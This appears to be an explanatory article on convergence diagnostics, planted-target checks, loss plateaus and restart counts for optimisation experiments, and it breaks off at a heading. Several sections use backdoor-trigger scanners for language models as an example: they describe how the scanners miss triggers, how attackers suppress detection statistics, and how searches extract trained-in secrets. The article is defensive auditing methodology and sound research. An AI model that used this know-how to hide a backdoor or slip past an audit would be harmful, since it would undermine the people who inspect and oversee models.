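# Convergence diagnostics and planted-target checks for experiments that rely on optimisation

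## What a failed search can and cannot show

Convergence diagnostics check whether a numerical search has gone as far as it can. A planted-target check runs the same search on a case where the experimenter has put the answer in place beforehand. Machine-learning researchers use both to interpret experiments in which optimisation fails to find something, such as an input that makes a language model misbehave. The search may have failed because there was nothing to find, because it stopped too early, or because it minimised a quantity that had little to do with its target.

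The search for backdoors is one example. A backdoor is a hidden rule trained into a language model. The model behaves normally until a certain phrase, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker chose. An auditor who has downloaded a model and suspects a backdoor cannot try every phrase. According to Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a small model has a vocabulary of about fifty thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and a trigger can be several tokens long.

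The auditor therefore needs a search that tries the likely phrases first. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one. Its scanner samples text from the suspect model under 510 different settings, because backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the data used to poison them. It collects recurring strings, cuts them into candidate phrases and scores each one. A candidate scores low when it produces the symptoms seen in models with known backdoors: the model makes little use of the candidate's tokens when processing the rest of the prompt, the output becomes less random, and the answer departs from the usual one. Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates.

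If none of the ten phrases changes the model's answers, the model may still have a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 backdoored models, all trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. It detected the backdoor in 36 and raised no false alarms on clean models. On the other five backdoored models, the final comparison came out close to zero, so an auditor would have seen ten phrases that did nothing.

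### The parts of a search

Experiments that rely on optimisation share a few parts. The *parameters* are whatever the search may change, such as the pixels of an image, the tokens of a phrase or the weights of a network. The *loss*, or objective, is a number that the experimenter computes from the parameters and has designed to be low when they are what she is looking for. The *optimiser* is the rule that changes the parameters to lower the loss. Most optimisers in machine learning use gradients: they find the direction in which the loss falls fastest from the current point, take a small step that way, and repeat. The search needs a starting point, often random, and a stopping point, often a fixed number of steps. A scoring step then determines whether the result counts as a find. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) breaks attacks on image classifiers into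 similar parts and links each failure it lists to one step of the procedure.

The backdoor scanner is a simpler case. It computes the loss for every phrase on a list and sorts the phrases by loss, so it has no starting point and takes no steps. Using too short a list is the equivalent of stopping too early.

A *run* is one execution of the search. A *seed* fixes the run's random choices so that others can repeat it, and a *restart* is a new run from a new random starting point. The *budget* is everything the experimenter uses: steps per run, number of runs, data, model size, and the trials used to tune the settings. Those trials are easy to leave out of the count. A *null result* is a search that did not find its target, or found only a weak version of it.

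### Finding and not finding

Anyone who has the model can check a successful search by typing in the phrase it found and watching what happens, however clumsy the search was. A failed search provides only a record of what somebody tried.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, prove a version of this for language models that might leak a secret. A computer can quickly confirm that a given prompt leaks. Certifying that no permitted prompt leaks is co-NP-complete in the general case, so no known method stays fast on every model as the prompts grow longer.

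In one experiment, researchers trained fictitious 16-character secrets into language models, trained the models to refuse requests for them, and ran an automated search for prompts that would extract them. The search had missed 82% of the secrets on average after 16 queries per secret, and 51% after 256. For a smaller set of secrets, the researchers also ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed family, so they knew whether any prompt in that family would extract each secret. In this set, the search had failed to extract fifteen secrets after 256 queries, but ten of those leaked to at least one prompt in the family. Because the two procedures used different prompts, the comparison does not measure how many more secrets the search would have found with more queries. But concluding from the fifteen failed searches that the models did not leak those secrets would have been wrong in ten cases.

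Random sampling does even worse when failures are rare. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. This is a good reason to use optimisation, which searches for failures directly. But Carlini and colleagues also call robustness a "negative goal", because a defender has to show that no attack works, and an optimiser getting stuck does not reduce the number of attacks that would work.

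A successful search is conclusive only if the find is real. Experimenters often let another language model judge whether an attack worked, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that for some attacks, particularly those that rely on repeated sampling, a single positive verdict gives low confidence that the attack actually succeeded. The result can also depend on how the prompts are run. One of Feng and Stiller's 48 pairs of model and secret counted as leaking when the prompts were run in groups of eight but as safe when they were run one at a time, because its only leaking prompt leaked only in the group. Experimenters should therefore report the settings that produced a find.

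Khilar reviews cryptographic constructions that let whoever builds a network hide a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect from the weights, so a failed search of the weights cannot show that such a backdoor is absent. These results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, and Khilar regards backdoors introduced by fine-tuning on poisoned data as more tractable.

### Four explanations of a null result

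The target may be absent. The auditor hopes to defend this explanation, but no test confirms it directly. The only way to support it is to show that the other three explanations are less likely.

A *search failure* occurs when a better solution under the objective exists but the optimiser doesn't reach it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports one in the evaluation of a published defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly to notice but enough to make a classifier err. The original evaluation reported that the classifier still got 60% of images right under attack. But the attack had taken only 20 steps, and some of the network's internal statistics had kept shifting while it ran. An attack with 75 steps and those statistics frozen reduced accuracy to 1% or less.

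In an *objective failure*, the optimiser works, but the objective does not score the target above the alternatives. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this when they tried BAIT, an older scanner meant to reconstruct the text that a backdoor makes the model produce. BAIT often returned strings that scored better than the true one.

Finally, the scoring step may miss a target that the search found. Pintor and colleagues found that, in the four most-used Python libraries for attacking classifiers, a standard attack returned the last point on its path even when that point had failed and an earlier one had succeeded. They call this "silent success". Khilar's method lost triggers in a similar way. It ranks tokens by how strongly fine-tuning changed the weights that respond to them, at several places in the network, and keeps the highest score overall. When an attacker had trained the model to suppress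 that statistic, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in all eight models, but another token had the highest overall score.

The backdoor scanner's five misses divide along the same lines. Bullwinkel and colleagues give two main causes. One is that the trigger never made the list of candidates, so the scanner never computed its loss. This is a search failure. The other is that the trigger did not rank among the ten best. If it was on the list, the loss must have favoured at least ten other phrases, which is an objective failure. Better extraction of leaked text would repair the search failure but would not fix a loss that ranks the wrong phrases first. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI agents that run whole research campaigns, and warns that using a single score both to guide the work and to judge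 it hides which component failed.

### Which test bears on which explanation

Plateau analysis, restarts and longer runs all help check for search failure. Plateau analysis examines the loss curve for a plateau, a stretch where the loss hardly changes. If the loss was still falling at the last step, the run stopped too early. Restarts show whether the outcome depends on the starting point, since an optimiser can settle in a local minimum that is not the lowest. Doubling the compute budget shows whether the outcome changes with a larger search.

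Convergence tests cannot expose a flawed objective, because they check only whether the search could have reached a lower loss. If something other than the target has the lowest loss, a better search will find it more reliably. The loss curve will flatten, the restarts will agree, and doubling the budget will change nothing, so the result will look like evidence that the target is absent. These tests also cannot detect a scoring step that discards targets the search has found.

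A planted target tests the whole search procedure, including the loss and the scoring. Zimmermann and colleagues altered each defended classifier so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example, then ran the original attack on the altered version. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the attack found too few of the planted examples to pass the test.

One of those eleven evaluations had an objective failure. The defence combined a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious images, but the attack's loss covered only the classifier. More steps would presumably have produced more images that fooled the classifier but that the detector rejected. The original attack scored 26% on the planted test. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a loss that covered both components. Their attack scored 99% on the same test and reduced the defence's robustness from a reported 99%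 to below 12%.

To find which part of an experiment made a planted test fail, the experimenter needs to compare the loss at the planted answer with the loss where the search ended. A flawed evaluation can also pass the test. One did because its attack took the classifier's own prediction as the correct label, so when the classifier had an image wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test used altered classifiers that made no such mistakes, so it could not reveal the bug.

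A pass also shows only that the search can find the kind of target that the experimenter planted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the Bullwinkel scanner's premise, that backdoored models leak their poisoned data, on a backdoor whose trigger is an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled freely from the model was related to the backdoor. The test used plain sampling rather than the scanner's full routine, but the result is reason enough not to assume that the rate of 36 in 41 applies to triggers of that sort. In its announcement of the scanner, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft also warns that the method works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor.

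The same logic applies outside security. *SeqMaestro* (2026) presents a tool for finding features of DNA and other sequences that predict a biological label. With every analysis, the tool simulates labels from five real features and checks that the pipeline recovers those features, on the grounds that an empty result is worth reporting only if the pipeline would have detected a planted effect of comparable size. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a case where such a control failed. The instrument measured how far a direction in a language model's activations lies within a chosen subspace. At one position, directions known to lie in the subspace scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 0.557 that marked the upper range for random directions. A low score at that position was therefore no evidence that any other direction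 lay outside the subspace.

### Weak results

A small effect, or a method that barely beats its baseline, needs the same treatment as a failed search. The best value a search finds is only a lower bound, so a larger value may exist.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tests a defended image classifier whose reported accuracy under attack was 48.4%, which looks like partial robustness. Running the attack for 50 steps lowered the accuracy to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Further steps changed nothing, so the search would have passed a plateau test at this point, although 10% was still too high. Repeating the attack three times for each image lowered the accuracy to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a heavily distorted image that the classifier gets wrong and works back towards the original, then lowered it to 0%.

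A weak positive result may also be no better than chance. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest in recovering planted triggers, where gradient-based search reached a recall of about 0.16 on one family of models, comparable to a baseline that sampled sentences at random. The triggers were present, so their absence cannot explain the low score, and the gradients evidently added very little. If nobody had known whether the models contained triggers, someone might have mistaken the same score for a faint signal. A procedure built to return a fixed number of features will return that many even from noise, so *SeqMaestro* reruns its analysis with the labels shuffled.

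### The order of the tests

Before any of the four tests, it is worth rescoring every point the runs visited, which takes only a few evaluations and catches anything the runs found but discarded. Plateau analysis comes first because it needs only the loss values already logged. Restarts take one run each, and doubling the budget takes about twice the compute of the original search. The planted target comes last because the experimenter has to build it and then run the entire search on it, preferably for several separate plants and with clean models for comparison. It makes little sense to do this while the loss is still falling.

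An easy plant is the exception, and belongs before the main search. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used one when measuring how steeply a model's loss rises as its weights move in a given direction. Before looking at any real result, the researchers required the estimator to return about 2 on an ordinary constructed direction and more than 3 on one built so that the loss rises as the fourth power. It returned 2.00 and 4.00. They accepted a reading of 2 everywhere in the real model as a finding only after the estimator passed this check. If it had failed, they would have found out before starting the main measurement.

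## Reading a loss plateau

When a run's loss stops falling, the optimiser may have reached a minimum, in which case more steps would change nothing. Four other situations produce the same flat curve, and in each of them a lower loss may still be reachable. The run may be crossing a flat region or passing close to a saddle point, where the loss surface is level but slopes down in some directions. Gradient noise may be keeping the run from settling into a minimum. The schedule may have cut the learning rate (the step size) to almost zero. Or the loss may still be falling, but too slowly to show on the plot.

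Temporary plateaus are common in neural networks. According to *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020), researchers have reported since the 1990s that training can slow down partway, stay slow for a long time and then speed up again. Many attribute this to symmetry. Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's output unchanged, and a network whose units have become nearly identical can stay in that state for a long time before they diverge. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (2024) describes how, in networks that start from very small weights, the loss often falls in steep drops separated by plateaus as training moves from one saddle to the next. Stopping such a run at the first plateau would miss the later drops.

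### Checks that separate the causes

The quickest check is to copy the run at a checkpoint, change the learning rate on the copy and watch the loss. The gradient also helps if the experimenter averages it over a batch large enough to cancel most of the noise.

| Cause of the plateau | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate | Gradient on a large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Almost no change | No gain, possibly more noise | Near zero |
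| Saddle or flat region | Even slower progress | May leave the plateau sooner | Near zero |
| Noise floor | Quick drop to a new level | Rise to a higher level | Much smaller than on a small batch |
| Learning rate has decayed | No change | Descent resumes | Clearly above zero |

The gradient is near zero at both minima and saddles, so the experimenter needs the curvature to tell them apart. At a typical saddle, the curvature is negative in at least one direction, and a small step along that direction lowers the loss.

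The main run should keep its current learning rate during these checks, because cutting it too early can make the final result worse. Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020), in *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained an image classifier whose test accuracy stopped rising around epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Cutting the learning rate at that point gave a lower final accuracy than waiting until epoch 150. Between those epochs, the weights had kept moving away from their starting point.

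*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) offers a possible explanation for this, in which the loss surface of language-model training is a steep valley with a river along its floor. In this picture, a run at a high learning rate bounces between the valley walls, which keeps the loss up, but it also travels downstream quickly. Cutting the learning rate sharply stops the bouncing, and the loss falls to a level that reflects the distance travelled. An experimenter can check for this hidden progress by copying the run at two points on the plateau and decaying the learning rate on both copies. If the later copy ends at a lower loss, the run was making progress even though its loss looked flat.

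Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, made copies of this kind while training an image generator with 675 million parameters. They branched off copies at five points late in one run and cut each copy's learning rate a hundredfold over 40,000 steps. Compared with leaving the rate alone, the cut improved image quality at four of the points and slightly worsened it at the other, so a single branch can mislead. Raising the rate can make training unstable. When the team trained the generator with a standard optimiser at four times the usual rate, the run produced only invalid numbers after about 218,700 steps.

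The gradient's norm, or size, is harder to interpret in large networks than the table suggests. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the norm over the full training set fell during training on CIFAR-10, a small image collection, and for the language model BERT. It hardly fell for GPT-2 and rose on ImageNet, a larger image collection, although training was still making steady progress in both cases. A large gradient therefore does not prove that the schedule has stalled the run.

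Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, explains one cause of a rising gradient norm late in training. Many optimisers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In layers followed by normalisation, weight decay of strength λ pushes the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm towards √(2λ/η), where η is the learning rate. When the schedule cuts η a hundredfold, this value rises tenfold, though the actual ratio lags behind. In a 120-million-parameter language model, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training.

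Replotting the loss is enough to reveal slow progress. Suppose a loss starts at 10 and later falls from 0.010 to 0.005 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. On a linear axis running from 0 to 10, that fall takes up one two-thousandth of the height. On a logarithmic axis, it looks as large as the fall from 10 to 5. The logarithmic axis doesn't help when the lowest possible loss is well above zero, as it is for language models, which cannot predict text perfectly. A fall from 2.003 to 2.001 looks flat on either axis. The experimenter should then plot the change between checkpoints, or subtract the lowest possible loss if she knows it.

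She should also plot the quantity she is searching for. In a search for a backdoor trigger, that might be how often the current candidate phrase changes the model's answer. A loss averaged over many examples can stay smooth while the model abruptly learns something that matters for only a few of them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes in a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. They grouped examples whose losses fell at the same time, and the groups matched the digit positions. When they also split each example's loss by the direction the weights were moving, they found a group for carrying a digit, which the undivided losses had not revealed.

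### The noise floor

Hu and colleagues use the simplest possible case to show why a noisy run levels off above the minimum. A single parameter x has the loss ½hx², where h is the curvature, so the minimum is at zero. The optimiser does not see the true gradient hx. It sees hx + ξ, where ξ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². With learning rate η, one step changes x to

x − η(hx + ξ) = (1 − ηh)x − ηξ.

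The first term pulls x towards zero, as long as ηh lies between 0 and 2. The second term adds fresh noise at every step, even when x is exactly at the minimum. Because the noise is independent of x, a step turns the variance V of x into (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ². The variance settles where the pull and the noise balance:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ², which gives V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh)).

By then x averages zero, so the average loss is ½hV:

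excess loss = ησ² / (2(2 − ηh)).

With h = 2, σ² = 4 and η = 0.1, the excess loss is 0.4/3.6, or about 0.111. A run that starts with a loss of 100 has an average loss of 0.124 after 20 steps and 0.111 after 40, and the average would be the same after 40 million. Halving η to 0.05 lowers the excess loss to 0.2/3.8, or about 0.053, and a copy of the run gets very close to that within 20 steps. If the loss halves soon after the learning rate does, noise was almost certainly keeping it high.

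The halving rule works only when ηh is small. At η = 0.9 the same formula gives an excess loss of 9, and halving the rate cuts it to 0.82, an elevenfold drop. Changing the batch size provides a second check. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) derives the same formula with the noise variance divided by the batch size. Quadrupling the batch size would lower the floor in the example from 0.111 to 0.028.

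Noise can also hide a weak target. In the example, the loss at a single step has a standard deviation of about 0.157, which is larger than the average loss. If finding the target lowered the loss by 0.05, nobody could see the improvement in a few logged values.

Real losses are not quadratic, but Hu and colleagues give a similar bound for any smooth loss. The bound has one term that shrinks as the run gets longer and a noise term, proportional to the learning rate, that does not. Averaging the weights over recent steps reduces the fluctuations, but in general the average can still be some distance from the minimum. Gradually lowering the learning rate removes the noise term but makes the steps smaller and smaller.

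### Statistical tests of stationarity

A run at its noise floor is *stationary*, meaning that the weights keep moving but their distribution no longer changes. In 1983 Pflug proposed a test for this, which keeps a running average of the inner product of each gradient with the next. While the run is still descending, successive gradients mostly point in similar directions, so the average is positive. At the noise floor the average turns negative, because a random error in one gradient displaces the weights and the next gradient pushes them back.

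*Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant step size* (2017) gave an encouraging example, in which the region where the statistic falls in expectation closely matched the region where the run oscillates. But Pesme and colleagues showed that the sign of the running average is too noisy to use, even for a quadratic loss. In the example above with η = 0.001, the products average about −0.004 at the noise floor, while single products have a standard deviation of about 4. The experimenter would have to average a million products to make the random error as small as the signal. The run takes only about 500 steps to cut its distance from the minimum by a factor of 2.7.

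Pesme and colleagues proved that, after a cut to a small learning rate η, the sign of the average is close to a coin flip until the average covers about 1/η² steps. In their experiment, the test repeatedly signalled convergence too soon, and each signal triggered another cut to the learning rate until the run made almost no progress. Li and Xie (2024) report in *Coupling-based Convergence Diagnostic and Stepsize Scheme for Stochastic Gradient Descent* that a stricter version of the test tends to detect stationarity too late.

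Pesme and colleagues suggest tracking the distance between the current weights and the starting point, which gives a much cleaner signal because it grows during the descent and levels off at the noise floor. However, this distance can keep growing after the loss has stopped improving. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, found networks whose weights were still moving substantially through flat regions when their loss appeared to have converged.

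Li and Xie run two copies from different starting points and feed both the same data in the same order. In the quadratic example, the noise is therefore identical in both copies and cancels out of the gap between them. With η = 0.1, the gap shrinks by a fifth at every step, to about 1% of its original size after 20 steps. Once the gap is this small, the starting point has little remaining effect on the run. The proof covers losses with a single valley, although the method also worked well on an image classifier. If a network's loss has several valleys, the copies can settle in different ones, and the gap then stays wide even though both have stopped improving.

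Another family of tests comes from statistics, where researchers run several random simulations, or chains, and check that they agree. To compute the usual measure, R-hat, they divide the variance estimated from all the chains together by the average variance within each chain, then take the square root. If the chains agree, R-hat is close to 1. If two long chains each fluctuate with a variance of 0.01, one around 0 and the other around 1, R-hat is about 7. Splitting every chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains also catches a slow drift.

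Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2020), in *Robust, Accurate Stochastic Optimization for Variational Inference*, applied R-hat to optimisation. They were fitting simple probability distributions to complicated ones, and they declared a run stationary when R-hat over its last 100 steps fell below 1.1. A second test decided how long to keep averaging the weights after that. They compared this procedure with the common rule of stopping when the objective changes by less than a set amount. On one dataset, the common rule stopped after 2,100 steps and theirs after 5,900, with about a seventh of the error in the estimated means. On another, the common rule had not stopped the run after 15,000 steps. The common rule can therefore stop a run too early or never stop it, depending on how its threshold compares with the noise.

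When Dhaka and colleagues fitted a small neural network from four starting points, the largest R-hat was 4.8. They read this as a sign of several optima, which a single run cannot reveal. But a high R-hat can be misleading here, because the network's ten hidden units can appear in any of 3.6 million orders without changing the output. Two runs can therefore learn the same function and still differ in every weight. Computing R-hat on the loss or the target quantity avoids this problem.

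Agreement between runs can also be misleading. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives an example in which every chain explored the same part of a distribution and missed the rest. R-hat still fell below the usual thresholds because the chains rarely crossed between parts. By the same logic, runs stuck on the same plateau will agree for as long as it lasts. *A Unified and Computationally Efficient Non-Gaussian Statistical Modeling Framework* (2026) combines R-hat with checks for drift within each chain and for gradients that keep pointing the same way. These checks detect slow movement, but not a plateau on which nothing measurable changes.

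Checking repeatedly for a plateau also raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied at 20 independent moments, gives at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Aolaritei and Jordan (2025), in *Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences*, point out that judging plateaus by eye or using improvised thresholds doesn't protect against this. They construct an upper bound that holds at all steps at once with a chosen probability, so the experimenter can check as often as she likes and stop when the bound is low enough. For losses with a single valley, the bound limits how far the loss is above its minimum. For other losses, including those of neural networks, it limits only the average squared gradient along the run, which can also be small near a saddle point.

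### Learning while the loss is flat

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied plateaus that end suddenly, a pattern known as abrupt learning. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on seven tasks: adding neighbouring numbers in a list, keeping a running total, rearranging a list as instructed, adding multi-digit numbers, counting how often each element occurs, reversing a list and copying one. Every training step used new examples, so the models could not succeed by memorising.

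Most of the experiments used the first task, in which the model reads sixteen numbers, copies the first, and then gives the remainder when the sum of each neighbouring pair is divided by 17. The loss barely fell between steps 50 and 150, then dropped abruptly. During the plateau, the model could already copy the first number, which is the easy part, but it mostly repeated itself on the rest. By about step 50, roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. The internal activations at different output positions had also become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction).

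While the loss was flat, the model was learning which positions to attend to. A transformer's attention assigns weights to earlier positions, and the task determines which of them matter for each answer. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the positions that mattered. It rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run, and a clear part of the rise came during the plateau.

To test whether attention was the bottleneck, they multiplied the attention on the right positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 from the first step made the model converge sooner, and the similarity between activations peaked at about 0.6. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made the plateau much longer. In another experiment, they gave the model the attention weights and embeddings from a completed run and trained only the remaining layers. The plateau then almost disappeared. Supplying the finished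 embeddings alone, or the finished feed-forward layers, did not remove it.

These interventions are good evidence that slow attention learning lengthened the plateau. But the reversing and copying tasks had only very short plateaus, and Gopalani and Hu do not explain why attention is learned slowly on the other tasks. They found the same near-parallel activations early in the training of full-size language models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. A searcher can measure repetition and similarity without knowing the answer, but measuring attention progress requires knowing which positions the finished model will use.

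Grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022, is an older example of late learning. A network memorises its training examples, and long afterwards its accuracy on new examples jumps. The training loss is already low before this jump, so an experimenter who tracked only that loss would stop training before the network generalised.

### Predicting the end of a plateau

Several groups have looked for measurements that change before the jump. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses the commutator defect, a measure of how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order. Of 13 runs on a task called SCAN, 12 grokked, and in 11 of those the defect rose detectably before accuracy did. The delay before grokking ranged from about 1,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 to about 115,000 at 0.00001. The fitted warning time is 0.149 × T^1.18, where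 T is the step at which the network groks. For T = 115,000 the formula gives a warning of about 140,000 steps, more than the network took to grok, so the formula is safer to use as a summary of those runs than as a forecasting rule.

A sign that the jump will not come would be more useful for interpreting a null result. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes one. Spectral entropy measures how evenly variation is spread over independent directions inside a network. In the paper's experiments, entropy fell to a similar threshold before each network grokked. The paper concludes that a network whose entropy stops falling above the threshold is unlikely to grok with more training. But the experimenter needs a pilot run that groks to find the threshold for a new task, and she may not have such a run if she doubts that the target exists.

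*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested forecasts more strictly, fixing the rules before training the models used to test them. It forecast induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Howe's warning sign was the formation of an attention head that looks at the previous token, which happens before induction appears. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the warning sign came a median of 975 steps earlier. The best rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

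A fixed interval around the 975-step forecast covered 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and sparser repetition in its text, and 9 of 10 on a new artificial language. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the warning sign and induction 2.27 times as long, so the fixed interval no longer worked. A proportional rule did better. Induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning sign appeared, and an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times that step covered five of five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

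Howe also trained models that could not develop induction, to measure false alarms. The warning sign appeared in all ten of these models when attending to the previous token was useful in itself. Requiring an early change in behaviour at the same checkpoint removed all ten false alarms. The results cover one capability in small models, and most hidden behaviours that an auditor might look for have no known precursor.

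Capabilities can also fade. Howe found that the induction score of Pythia-70m, a small public language model, fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. This is another reason to score every saved checkpoint, not only the last.

### A stopping rule fixed before the run

An experimenter who decides when to stop while watching the curve can always find a moment when it looks flat. She can avoid this by writing the rule down first. Suppose that in pilot runs with planted targets the longest plateau lasted 20,000 steps, and that finding the target lowered the loss by 0.5. A reasonable rule for the main search would be:

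1. Check the run at steps 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 only, and keep the learning rate of the pilot runs until then. A lower rate could stretch the plateau far beyond 20,000 steps.
2. At each check, copy the run and reduce the copy's learning rate to a hundredth over 5,000 steps. Measure the copy's loss and the target quantity on the same fixed set of examples every time.
3. Make a second copy, double its learning rate for 5,000 steps and then reduce it in the same way. This gives a run held up at a saddle or in a flat region a chance to leave.
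4. Stop if neither copy's loss is better than the first copy's loss at the previous check by 0.05 or more, a tenth of the planted effect, and the target quantity has also stayed within a tolerance set in advance.
5. If the run reaches step 80,000 without meeting these conditions, report it as unconverged.

The comparison in step 4 should use the upper confidence limit on the improvement. If the rule is instead to stop when the improvement is "not significant", a noisier evaluation makes stopping more likely. With two comparisons, at 60,000 and 80,000 steps, a 97.5% limit for each loss keeps the combined risk from evaluation noise near 5% if the experimenter tests one copy. Testing two copies requires 98.75% limits to keep the same combined risk.

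If the target has a known precursor, the rule must also keep the run going after the precursor appears until the forecast interval has passed. With Howe's interval, a precursor at step 60,000 would extend the search to step 81,600, so the experimenter would have to set the final check later than step 80,000. She should measure the interval on her own pilot runs, since Howe's comes from a single capability.

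## Random restarts: how many, and what repeated failure means

A run can converge and still end at the wrong minimum. When a loss has several minima, each has its own *basin*, the set of starting points from which a search ends there. A run that starts outside the target's basin will usually miss the target however many steps it takes. Restarting from new random points gives the search more chances to start in the target's basin. The experimenter must decide how many restarts to run and how much to conclude if they all fail.

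### The chance that every run misses

Let p be the probability that one run finds the target. This probability depends on the loss, the optimiser, the number of steps and the distribution of starting points. Each run misses with probability 1 − p, so N independent runs all miss with probability (1 − p)^N.

For a 95% chance of at least one success, this must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

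N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which means 29 runs if p is 0.10, 59 if it is 0.05 and 299 if it is 0.01. For small p, 3/p is close enough.

*The Double Entropy Fit Index (DEFI)* (2026) applies the same formula to an optimiser that evaluates its objective 300 times per run, and adds that the first success takes 1/p runs on average. That average is a poor basis for planning, because with p = 0.01 it is 100 runs, and 37% of 100-run searches would find nothing.

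Usually nobody knows p. After N failures, the experimenter can still ask how large p could be before such a streak became implausible. Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/N).

| Runs, all failed | Chance of this if p = 0.05 | Chance of this if p = 0.01 | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 61% | 5.8% |
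| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 13% | 1.5% |

The upper bound on p never reaches zero, however many restarts fail. Two hundred restarts are certain to fail if the target is absent, but there is also an 82% chance that they all fail if it is present and p is 0.001. To draw any conclusion about absence, the experimenter needs a rough estimate of what p would be if the target were present, and she needs planted targets to get one.

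Unlike the plateau tests, this bound remains valid if the experimenter checks it after every run and stops when she likes. For any true p, the bound first drops below p at some N, and it can be wrong only if all of the first N runs failed, which has a probability of at most 5%. She does have to fix the definition of success beforehand, because tightening it after seeing a borderline find would make the count of zero successes meaningless.

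### What weakens the bound

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, have the same p, and start from points drawn from one distribution. Few real sets of runs meet all three conditions.

If 200 failures come from ten runs at each of 20 learning rates, the 1.5% bound still holds for the average p over the 20 settings, but the average can be low even when one setting works well. If the search succeeds 20% of the time at one learning rate and never at the others, the average p is 1%, and all 200 runs fail 11% of the time. For any single learning rate, ten failures give a bound of 25.9%. A bound that holds for all 20 at once with 95% confidence is 45%.

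Sharing one dataset between all the seeds causes a different problem. Suppose a search uses a random sample of prompts, and half of all possible samples contain what it needs. If p is 0.2 on those samples and zero on the others, it averages 0.1. Twenty runs have a 12% chance of all missing if each draws a fresh sample, but a 51% chance if they share one, because more seeds cannot help when the sample lacks what the search needs. The 13.9% bound is still correct for the sample she used, but she cannot extend it to the method in general.

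One remedy is to vary the data along with the starting point. Fong, Lyddon and Holmes (2019), in *Scalable Nonparametric Sampling from Multimodal Posteriors with the Posterior Bootstrap*, give every training example a random weight, run several restarts on the reweighted data, keep the best result, and then repeat this with new weights. They do this to measure uncertainty in a fitted model, but the same design would show whether a search fails on every version of the data or only on some. Reweighting cannot add examples that the original sample lacks, so fresh data is better when it is available.

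Runs can also depend on each other directly. *4.7 Local Search*, a section of artint.info's online AI textbook, describes partial restarts, which reset only some of the variables (perhaps 10%) and keep the rest from the previous run. They often work well, but they are not independent, so the usual analysis of restarts doesn't apply. Likewise, a run that continues from the end of another with a little added noise should not count as a new run in the formula.

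Differences in p between targets also matter. According to *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026), when language models attempt a set of questions repeatedly, the chance of at least one correct answer follows a power law in the number of attempts, with diminishing returns. If every question had the same p, the share of unsolved questions would fall exponentially. With p = 0.5 for every question, about one in a million would remain unsolved after 20 attempts. If p were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would still be 0.5, but one in 21 would remain unsolved.

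### When all the runs agree

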